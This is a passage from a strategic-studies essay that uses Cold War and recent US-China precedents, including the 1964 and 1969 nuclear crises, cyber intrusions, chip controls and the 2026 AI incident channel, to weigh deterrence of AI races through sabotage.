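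American officials also considered a public threat. In September 1964 William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, suggested that a speech could hint at preventive action. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil the attack, frighten other countries and give Beijing a justification for its bomb. MAIM's proponents want states to make their threats clear, so the same objections apply to their proposal.

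On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let the Chinese test go ahead rather than attack without provocation. The advisers left open the options of attacking if war broke out for another reason and of approaching Moscow once more. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador made clear that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October. The president was running for election as the peace candidate and wanted to avoid fighting China over Vietnam, so the planner's analysis may not have been decisive.

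In terms of the inequality for the state making a threat, Robert Johnson gave a low estimate of *S*, the value of stopping the rival, and drew attention to *r* × *C*, the expected cost of retaliation. His estimate of *S* is the part of his argument that applies least well to AI, because an American president who believed that a Chinese laboratory was about to achieve permanent dominance would not accept that the balance of power was safe. But the risk of retaliation is much greater now than in 1964, when China could not strike the American mainland and Washington still decided not to attack.

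### A programme that American intelligence misread

The case also supports Arnold's argument that deterrence is difficult when states cannot see what their rivals are building. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and wrongly identified a plant at Baotou as a plutonium reactor. In August 1964, satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, the test site in western China. The CIA still predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, because it thought China had too little plutonium.

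The bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Robert Johnson had thought China might never be able to complete. The plant had produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium in January. A raid on Baotou that summer would probably not have stopped the test, and Washington might have believed for months that the raid had succeeded. American satellites are far better today, but a new AI training method is much harder to find than an enrichment plant.

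It is unclear how much Beijing knew about the American plans, but it had reason to suspect them. In autumn 1963 the well-connected columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the Saturday Evening Post that Kennedy's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop the Chinese bomb by whatever means necessary. Taiwanese pilots were also flying American U-2 spy planes over the nuclear sites, and China shot several down. But Washington never made a formal demand, so the case shows what restrained the United States from attacking but not whether China would have yielded.

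Threats could also have made the programme more valuable to Beijing. American officials recognised in October 1963 that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China in deterring an attack on its territory, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. China later began building a plutonium plant inside a mountain near Chongqing, taking the programme underground as Robert Johnson had predicted, although nobody had attacked it.

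### The ambush on Zhenbao and the refused call

By 1969 China had only a few nuclear weapons, and its alliance with the Soviet Union had collapsed. The two countries disputed small river islands along their eastern border. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how a clash over one of these islands led to nuclear threats.

Chinese commanders had been preparing an attack since January 1968, when a fight on another island killed four Chinese. On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers hid in foxholes on Zhenbao. The next morning a smaller group walked openly towards the island, shouting Maoist slogans, and Soviet border guards came out to send it away as usual. The Chinese opened fire. Mao had approved the operation, and most historians think he wanted to deter the Soviet Union, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous summer and was reinforcing its border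 with China.

Moscow drew the opposite conclusion. If China would attack when it was so much weaker, Soviet leaders had to wonder what it might do later. On 15 March the two sides fought on Zhenbao for nine hours. The Soviets, who probably started this second battle, fired about 10,000 artillery rounds and used a new rocket launcher. Mao reportedly told his forces to stop fighting.

On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to call Mao on a direct line left over from the alliance. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Kosygin then asked his embassy in Beijing to arrange a conversation with Mao or Premier Zhou Enlai. China rejected this too, saying that a direct line was no longer advantageous and that Moscow should use diplomatic channels.

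The day after Kosygin's call, Mao nevertheless told Zhou to prepare for negotiations. Beijing did not take up formal Soviet proposals for talks on 29 March and 11 April, answering the second with advice to "calm down a little and do not get excited". But in May it agreed to a meeting on navigation of the border rivers. A technical subject was evidently easier to discuss than the border itself. This offers some hope that engineers could talk during an AI accident.

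### How the Soviet threat became credible

The Soviet nuclear threats began as hints. On 15 March Soviet radio, broadcasting in Mandarin, described the power and range of Soviet nuclear missiles and told listeners that China had nothing comparable. When Western newspapers reported a nuclear threat, Moscow denied making one. It continued to hint at nuclear attack and deny making threats throughout the crisis.

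In early April Zhou told Mao that the Soviets were making an empty show of strength. Beijing had other reasons to wait. Mao was busy with a party congress that month, the first since the 1950s, and tension with Moscow helped him rally support.

In August the Soviet threat became much harder to dismiss. Soviet troops destroyed a Chinese patrol at Tielieketi, in Xinjiang, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. According to declassified documents from the National Security Archive (2001), some American officials were already speculating about such an attack. On 27 August CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments.

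Gerson argues that this news convinced Beijing the threat was real. A bluffing government can easily broadcast threats, but it has less reason to ask other countries how they would react. The United States had also taken the inquiries seriously enough to publicise them.

On 11 September Kosygin met Zhou at Beijing airport on his way home from Ho Chi Minh's funeral in Hanoi. By Chinese accounts, Zhou raised the reports of a planned strike and said that China would treat an attack on its nuclear sites as war and fight to the end. The two men agreed to ease the border conflict and resume negotiations. Yet Chinese leaders became more frightened after the meeting. A few days later a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB wrote in a London newspaper that the Soviet Union might strike Lop Nur.

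Mao and Lin Biao, the defence minister, began to suspect that Moscow would use the negotiations as cover for a surprise nuclear attack. Gerson finds little reliable evidence for this fear. By mid-October Mao and other leaders had left Beijing. On 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). The order came from Lin's staff, and historians dispute whether Mao had approved it first. The Soviet negotiators arrived two days later, and no attack came.

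### Did the threat work?

Gerson considers 1969 a rare success for nuclear compellence, because China refused Soviet proposals in the spring and accepted talks after it came to believe the threats. The timing supports him, but Mao had told Zhou in March to prepare for negotiations, so the threat may have brought forward a meeting Beijing already expected to hold. The defeat in Xinjiang and the end of the party congress could also have made Chinese leaders more willing to talk.

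Moscow gained little beyond the talks. The two sides did not reach a conclusive border settlement for more than a decade. China also held two nuclear tests in late September, less than three weeks after the airport meeting. Moscow had not made ending the nuclear programme a condition for peace, but the tests show that a believable threat to destroy the programme did not by itself persuade China to pause it. Beijing also drew closer to the United States, which Moscow did not want.

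MAIM would require a rival to give up a project it thought vital, which is a larger concession than the Soviet Union obtained from China. China could also attend talks without conceding anything. A demand to discuss AI safety is therefore more likely to succeed than a demand to stop a training run.

The other problem is that Moscow's threat, which was meant to frighten China into negotiating, also prompted an evacuation and a nuclear alert. During the crisis, the American official John Holdridge warned a Soviet diplomat that the fighting could spread if "some junior lieutenant" made a wrong decision, according to notes at the National Security Archive. If Washington asked its allies how they would react to an attack on Chinese data centres, Beijing would probably hear of it and believe the threat. It might then move its most important AI work, disperse its leaders and put forces on alert,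 and Washington could mistake any of these steps for preparations to attack.

It is still uncertain whether Moscow intended to strike. If it did, the prospect of a long conventional war probably did more to restrain it than China's small nuclear force. Gerson finds that Beijing relied mainly on its huge army and its readiness to fight a prolonged war on its own territory. China could likewise respond to sabotage of its AI programmes in whatever domain suits it best, so American planners should not assume that retaliation would be limited to American data centres.

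### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

No government has publicly shown that a foreign power used a cyberattack to sabotage a Chinese strategic programme. The available evidence concerns China's own preparations for sabotage and its complaints about American intrusions.

In May 2023 Microsoft exposed a hacking group it calls Volt Typhoon, which American officials say works for the Chinese state. The following February, American security agencies said the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some for at least five years. They thought it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying.

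Beijing denied responsibility, and a Chinese state cybersecurity centre claimed in 2024 that the United States had invented the story. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The American officials present took these indirect remarks as a tacit admission and a warning. The report relies on American accounts, and Beijing has not confirmed it.

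If the report is right, a state can deny a cyber operation in public and use it as a threat in private. This partly answers the objection that sabotage under MAIM cannot both be unattributable and serve as a message. But the meeting took place about a year and a half after Microsoft exposed the group, and the Americans still had to interpret what they heard, so a warning about a training run would need to be faster and plainer.

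Chinese military writing helps explain why such operations might look safe to the PLA. Kaufman and Hartnett found that some PLA authors consider cyber and space warfare less escalatory than traditional combat. Johnston reports a belief among PLA specialists that attackers are hard to identify. An officer who held both views would see little risk in a cyberattack. However, these PLA writers are describing methods that China might use, and they might be less relaxed about an attack on China.

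Chinese authorities now claim they can identify attackers. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and accused them of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games. In October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long intrusion into the centre that keeps China's standard time, and claimed to have identified 42 cyber tools.

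Outsiders cannot verify these accusations, which are also useful propaganda after years of American complaints about Chinese hacking. They don't prove that PLA specialists have changed their minds about attribution. But an American saboteur would be unwise to count on anonymity when Chinese agencies are practised at blaming the NSA. Those agencies could also blame the NSA for a failure it did not cause.

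### Silence, protest and retaliation

Beijing does not always publicise a foreign operation when it discovers one. According to the New York Times, China destroyed a CIA network between 2010 and 2012, killing at least a dozen informants and imprisoning others. The public learned about this only in 2017, from former American officials. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese laboratory and heard no complaint, it could not assume that China had failed to notice or had decided to do nothing.

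Beijing is more likely to protest when publicity helps it answer an American accusation or when the other side has already made the matter public. In May 2014 Washington indicted five PLA officers for hacking American companies. China denied the charges and quickly suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. It has treated military talks similarly, so a public dispute over sabotage could close the channel the two governments need to contain it.

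China is not publicly known to have answered a cyber operation with military force. This is some reason to expect a limited response to minor interference. It is weak evidence of how China would respond to serious sabotage, because no known operation has destroyed anything in China that its leaders thought essential.

On the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the Chinese record fits the two ends better than the middle:

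| Form of sabotage | Nearest precedent | China's response | Likely response to AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet interference | CIA spying and alleged NSA intrusions | Secret countermeasures, with public accusations in some cases | Silence or protest, possibly with covert retaliation |
| Open cyberattack | None; the 2014 indictments show only how Beijing treated a public accusation | Denial and suspended talks | Retaliation is plausible, but its form is very uncertain |
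| Physical attack on Chinese soil | The Soviet threat of 1969 | Warning of war, evacuation and nuclear alert | Military retaliation is likely |

The middle row matters most for MAIM because an open cyberattack is meant to show resolve without starting a war, and there is no close precedent for how Beijing would respond.

### How the risk of retaliation changes the saboteur's choice

To illustrate the choice between forms of sabotage with invented numbers, suppose that stopping a Chinese AI project is worth 50 points to Washington. The expected gain from each form is 50 points multiplied by its chance of success. Dividing that gain by the points Washington would lose if China retaliated gives the break-even chance of retaliation. If the actual chance is higher, Washington should hold back.

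| Form of sabotage | Chance of success | Expected gain | Cost of retaliation | Break-even chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet interference | 40% | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Open cyberattack | 60% | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Missile strike | 90% | 45 | 500 | 9% |

In an example where Washington would gain 30 points from an open cyberattack on China but lose 100 if China retaliated, a 20 per cent chance of retaliation gives the attack an expected net gain of 10 points. A 40 per cent chance gives it an expected net loss of 10. Beijing could therefore deter the attack without making retaliation certain, by raising Washington's estimate of the chance above 30 per cent.

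If successful sabotage would make a racing state lose the prize plus an equal further amount, the threat deters only if the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 50 per cent. Quiet interference is easier for Washington to use, but in this example it succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, so it would not deter the laboratory even if Washington were certain to try it. A missile strike could deter the laboratory, but Washington would rarely dare to launch one.

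The result depends heavily on the value of stopping the project. If sabotage brings only a short delay worth 10 points, the break-even probability of retaliation for an open cyberattack falls from 30 to 6 per cent. If Washington thinks its survival is at stake and puts the value at 500, the expected gain is 300, three times the loss from retaliation, so it attacks even if retaliation is certain. This is the main reason to doubt that the restraint of 1964 would be repeated in an AI race. But a government that valued its own project so highly would also be harder to deter, so the same belief makes both sabotage and racing more likely.

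### The case for deniable sabotage

The best argument for sabotage deterrence is that both governments might prefer to say nothing. Large training runs often suffer hardware faults. If an American operation corrupted a run and the damage looked like another fault, the laboratory could repair it without a public crisis. Even if Chinese investigators found the cause, the public would not know about it, so Xi would face no angry crowds or demands to explain a national humiliation. This would make the sixth assumption, that each side can back down, much easier to satisfy.

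This kind of restraint has precedents. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and Washington kept it quiet to avoid pressure for a wider war. In the Vietnam War, American bombing killed Chinese soldiers in North Vietnam, and neither government treated those deaths as the start of a war between them. Beijing also kept its casualties at Galwan from the public for eight months. China can evidently absorb losses quietly when it wants to avoid a larger conflict.

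But the Chinese soldiers died in another country, and none of these cases involved an attack on a project that might decide the balance of power. Silence would also be hard to keep up if sabotage were frequent enough to matter. A single failure could pass for an accident, but repeated failures at the leading laboratory would look deliberate. Engineers might talk, or American officials might tell a newspaper, as they did about the Geneva meeting.

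Sabotage that passes for an accident also sends no message. Washington would need to tell Beijing privately that it was responsible and would do it again, without giving Beijing a reason to make the matter public. The Geneva meeting suggests that such a message is possible. But the diplomats who received the message there were discussing intrusions that had not yet caused serious disruption. A government would find it much harder to stay silent about losing the country's most important AI system.

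## Whether Beijing would treat its AI programme as a core interest

China has given way in some disputes and fought over others, so its reaction to sabotage of its AI programme would depend heavily on how its leaders classify AI. If they counted it among their core interests, the usual Chinese advice to show restraint in a crisis might no longer apply. No prominent official text appears to name AI as a core interest, though Beijing has left itself room to do so.

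### The right to development

The State Council published the best-known list of China's core interests in a 2011 white paper. The list covers sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, reunification, the political system and social stability, and the "basic safeguards" for sustainable economic and social development. AI could fit under security or development, but the paper predates the current technology. The government's 2017 AI plan called AI a strategic technology and aimed to make China a world leader in it by 2030, but did not call it a core interest.

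Xi has come closer when speaking to American presidents. In April 2024 he told Biden that China would not "sit back and watch" if Washington insisted on containing its high-tech development, according to the Chinese account in Pekingnology's *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Joe Biden on the Phone*. The phrase resembles "cannot stand idly by", which Godwin and Miller list among the phrases Beijing uses to hint at force. Xi used similar words about Taiwan in the same call.

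Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima in November 2024. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. Another ministry text dates the four to their 2022 meeting in Bali. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, interprets the 2024 version as an attempt to set the ground rules for Trump's second term.

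The Lima account mentions AI separately, as a global challenge on which the two countries should cooperate, like climate change. A Chinese official could still argue that AI is high technology, that blocking high technology deprives China of development, and that development is a red line. Beijing could make that argument in a short speech in the middle of a crisis.

But the list is a poor guide to when China would use force. American officials regularly criticise China's human rights record, and Beijing responds with protests or sanctions rather than force. The Commerce Ministry uses its language just as loosely. It promised to defend China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" against an American chip rule (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), and two weeks later it used the same phrase to defend China's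 own business regulations (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*, 2026).

### An attack on Chinese soil

Whether Beijing classes AI as a core interest matters much less if a saboteur blows up a data centre in China, because sovereignty and territorial integrity are core interests whatever the building contains. In 1969, Zhou Enlai could warn that China would treat a strike on its nuclear sites as war without having to show that the nuclear programme was also a core interest.

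It is harder to tell whether Beijing would treat cyber sabotage as an attack on a core interest. Beijing maintains that its sovereignty covers networks and computers on its territory, and by that standard an American agency that corrupted a training run in Guizhou would violate Chinese sovereignty. But Beijing has not treated every break-in by foreign spies as an attack on its territory. Its response would probably depend more on the amount of damage, and whether anyone died, than on the legal principle.

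Washington can also slow Chinese AI by withholding chips or putting pressure on foreign suppliers, which threatens China's development but not its territory. Sabotaging data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad falls somewhere in between. A saboteur might consider a site in Malaysia safer to attack than one in Guizhou, but Malaysia would then be a victim too, and Beijing could still complain of an attack on Chinese companies. If American rules push more of this computing back to China, sabotage will more often mean an attack on Chinese soil.

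### Chinese views of superintelligence and MAIM

MAIM assumes that China would see an American superintelligence as a threat to its survival. Little public Chinese writing seems to address that assumption directly, and Beijing does not appear to have taken a position on MAIM. Most of the arguments about what China would fear come from Americans. Delaney's review, for instance, covers the original proposal, the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja, and criticism from people at three American organisations.

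Chinese leaders and scientists have spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI. According to Global Times (2026), Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. In October 2025 Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua University, signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. MAIM's proponents also expect China to fear American control of AI, but these statements are not evidence of that fear.

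Chinese officials talk about competition mainly by saying that Washington is holding China back. On 1 December 2026 the Commerce Ministry described the latest chip rule as an attempt to suppress China's AI development. Chinese experts in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* said such moves would not stop it. Anyone who really believes this has little reason to think an American lead would be permanent, though experts could hardly say the opposite in a party newspaper.

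Other evidence also suggests that Beijing does not yet see itself in a race for survival. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had made for the Chinese market. A government that expected to lose everything within months would probably have let them keep buying it. But Beijing also distrusted American hardware and wanted customers for Chinese chipmakers, and it may have thought the delay to its AI programme was worth accepting.

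Chinese industry is also familiar with the idea of superintelligence, which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described as the ultimate goal in September 2025. Official silence is weak evidence that Beijing doesn't fear permanent defeat, because a government with that fear would have good reason not to advertise it.

Delaney thinks the fear might never arise if China can copy or steal American advances quickly enough to stay close. But a shortage of computing power could make China fall behind even if it had the same models, so chip controls could help create the fear on which MAIM depends. Washington could promise not to use its lead to overthrow the Communist Party, but Delaney doubts the promise would bind the United States once it was dominant. He suggests rules that forbid American AI systems to help overthrow foreign governments, but admits that Washington may be reluctant to accept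 such a limit.

### Chip controls and rare earths, 2022 to 2025

American export controls are the only case so far in which China's AI programme is the target. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The table lists the main later steps, including the tariffs of April 2025, which were not about AI but led to China's most effective countermeasure. The scale given for each response is a rough judgement.

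| American step | Main Chinese response | Delay | Scale of response | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Complaint to the World Trade Organization, then export licences for gallium and germanium | 2 months, then 9 months | Much smaller | None |
| October 2023: tighter chip rules | Export licences for graphite | 3 days | Smaller | None |
| December 2024: wider curbs on chip technology | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 1 day | Roughly comparable | China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
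| April 2025: tariffs on most countries | Matching tariffs and export licences for seven rare earths | 2 days | Comparable, with severe effects on manufacturers | Tariff truce in May, but the licences remained |
| September 2025: export restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Much wider rare-earth controls | 10 days | Larger | Both sides suspended their measures after a summit |
| November 2026: limits on remote access to chips | Threat of countermeasures | 1 day | No acknowledged countermeasure by 1 December | None |

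China's replies became faster as it gained practice. In 2023 it gave exporters about four weeks' notice of the gallium and germanium rules and six weeks' notice of the graphite rules, and foreign buyers could still apply for licences. But the ban of December 2024 took effect at once and singled out the United States. The Commerce Ministry had almost certainly prepared it in advance, because such an order takes more than a day to draft. Although Beijing has been slow to respond in military crises, it can respond within a day when one ministry has a plan ready and permission to use it.

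Beijing's response also depended on more than the harm to its AI programme. China first restricted rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, after Trump's tariffs threatened its whole export economy, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) recounts. Within weeks, foreign carmakers were short of magnets. China widened the controls in October 2025 after Washington extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries. The wider controls introduced case-by-case review of rare earths for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses, so Beijing was now threatening the American AI supply chain in return.

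Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff the next day. Less than three weeks later he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls and the minerals ban, and Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down. Each side could say it had only paused its measures, which made the truce easy to accept and left both able to resume them.

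### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies were getting round the chip controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls released a rule to stop them, which it said it had issued at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). Under the rule's main test, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That roughly equals the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100s, a chip launched in 2022. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre.

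The potential harm is large. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Chinese companies get nearly a third of their AI computing power through remote access. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

Beijing's warning came one day later, on 17 November, when the Foreign Ministry condemned the rule as economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". The Commerce Ministry was more specific, threatening countermeasures if Washington insisted on going its own way. In June the ministry had protested against another American move on chips but made no threat, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The November warning was therefore stronger, but it came from spokesmen, who rank well below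 Xi on Godwin and Miller's scale.

The next day Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport, something he had never done for a foreign leader. The Chinese account of their talks left out the chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban for two months, to 27 January 2027. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. VOA adds that general licensing requirements and a ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

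China announced new export controls on legged robots and related technology on 30 November. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives the official reasons as the robots' military uses and China's non-proliferation duties, and does not mention chips. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the controls a tit-for-tat response to American restrictions on foreign robots in July. The controls are therefore weak evidence that China retaliated for the chip rule.

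Several things explain Beijing's restraint. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Beijing saw that divisions within the US administration were behind the new curbs, and so had reason to preserve its relationship with Trump. Xi also wants stable relations before the 2027 party congress. The harm from the curbs was still uncertain, since overseas data centres had 90 days to obtain licences. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China still had many options.

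The two-month extension keeps one of those options readily available. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University calls it a "re-escalation switch", to be used if Washington's next move on chips goes further. So Beijing mostly accepted the existing rule for now and tried to deter the next one. The new expiry date also falls about three weeks before the data centres' 90 days run out, but Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund gives a simpler explanation, that the date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce.

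### Economic retaliation as a guide to sabotage

The chip dispute is good evidence that Beijing does not treat every attack on its AI progress as an attack on a core interest. Washington put almost a third of Chinese companies' computing power at risk, and two days later Xi embraced Trump on the tarmac. The same leaders would decide how to respond to sabotage, and in the chip dispute they weighed the harm against what they stood to lose by retaliating.

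China also tends to retaliate where it is strong. It responded to chip controls by restricting mineral exports because it produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite. If American hackers wrecked a Chinese training run, Beijing could cut off those minerals instead of responding with a similar attack. American officials should include that risk in *C*, the cost of retaliation, even when the sabotage is covert. Beijing also learned in 2025 that severe pressure can make Washington retreat, and may be quicker to apply it next time.

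But sabotage would destroy Chinese property, whereas an export control only withholds an American product. Companies can plan around a licensing rule over several months, but sabotage can wreck a data centre at once and may kill people. The Commerce Ministry handles trade disputes with published notices, dates and exemptions. Xi, the PLA and the security services would handle the response to sabotage, and they have no comparable public routine for it. The Busan truce worked because each government could suspend its own measures, but physical damage can't be reversed that way.

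China's patience may also depend on its confidence that it can catch up. If that confidence explains why Chinese leaders restrained themselves in November, the episode is a poor guide to what they would do after concluding that they could not. Delaney adds that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. AI would then be part of a dispute over an acknowledged core interest, whether or not AI is on the official lists.

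The trade record is a reasonable guide to how China would respond to interference that slows its AI companies without destroying anything, but a poor guide to how it would respond to a wrecked laboratory. The record also offers a model for a pause, in which Washington and Beijing could each suspend a particular kind of training run for a few months. The suspension would lapse unless both renewed it, so neither would have to renounce the work in public. But every expiry date could become a deadline, as 27 January already has for minerals.

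## The AI incident channel agreed in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By late November neither government had publicly explained what counts as an incident, who would answer a warning or what the recipient would have to do.

### From Geneva to the trade talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments announced no second round while Biden was president. In a Lawfare article published a few weeks after the Geneva talks, *The U.S. and China Need an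 AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) urged the diplomats to agree on practical safeguards before the technology outpaced them.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side could verify that the other's forces complied, and they did not set up an office to call if something went wrong.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times lists better communication about AI risks as one result of the first two summits. Little is public about what they agreed on AI in May. The clearest result of that summit was a Board of Trade.

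By September, economic officials were running the AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying the dialogue took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations. He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who runs those consultations, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from 聯合新聞網. American officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met, but Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

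Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, connects the line with a near miss that CNN had reported two days before the trade talks. That spring, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment and neither government has linked the episode to the channel, so the only evidence for the connection is the order of the dates. If the story is right, a line run by the Treasury would probably not have helped, because the mistake happened inside the military and commanders do not warn a ship's government before a secret boarding.

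### How the two September texts differ

The two governments published separate statements. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese statement and describes the American one as similar but using a different name for the technology.

| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | AI |
| The choice of term | The leaders agreed to use SI | Keeps AI |
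| The talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| The line | A channel for SI incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The difference may only be one of wording, since VOA, the American government broadcaster, explains SI as another name for AI. But taken literally, "super intelligence" would exclude almost every accident so far. An American lawyer could decide that an ordinary program breaking into a network was not an SI incident, while Chinese police were already investigating it as an AI attack. A one-line glossary stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent this.

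"Incident" is harder to define. A caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese outlet Caixin, describes a channel for "AI-related" incidents, which could cover nearly anything. Bessent's version is narrower. He wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

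A broad definition would let each government use the line to make accusations. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the trade talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models. If Washington sent such complaints through the incident channel, Chinese officials would soon treat every message as political. Huxiu reports that the governments still disagreed over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and that China would not accept a threshold set by one side.

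It is also unclear which Chinese institution will run the line. On 28 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman, asked whether China had given up its broader, multilateral approach to AI for a narrow American one, said that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). On 8 October another spokesperson, asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, referred the reporter to the "competent department", which she did not name (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). An American ambassador who called the Foreign Ministry in an AI emergency, as Prueher did after the aircraft collision in 2001, might therefore reach a ministry that is not responsible for the channel.

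### What the Shenzhen meeting settled

Expectations for November were fairly high. On the 10th, Bessent talked about a direct alert channel and about shared methods for testing models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and Xi called for more coordination on AI safety. The account does not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails, but the Chinese account includes no such agreement.

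Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Nobody has said publicly whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

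The summit therefore produced at most a spoken principle, whose details come from one American official, and the status of the incident line did not change from September. The next round of the AI dialogue was separate from the summit. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two governments had confirmed it for the 27th, and on 24 November Caixin still described it as due that month. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives officials another deadline for settling the details.

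### The US-Soviet hotline and the accidents agreement

Ruhl proposed modelling an AI line on two Cold War agreements. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its urgent cables to a telegraph company's messenger, and the ambassador later recalled hoping he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The hotline memorandum of June 1963 set up a teleprinter circuit between Washington and Moscow, with a radio backup. Each government promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Operators tested the circuit every hour. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Six Day War of June 1967.

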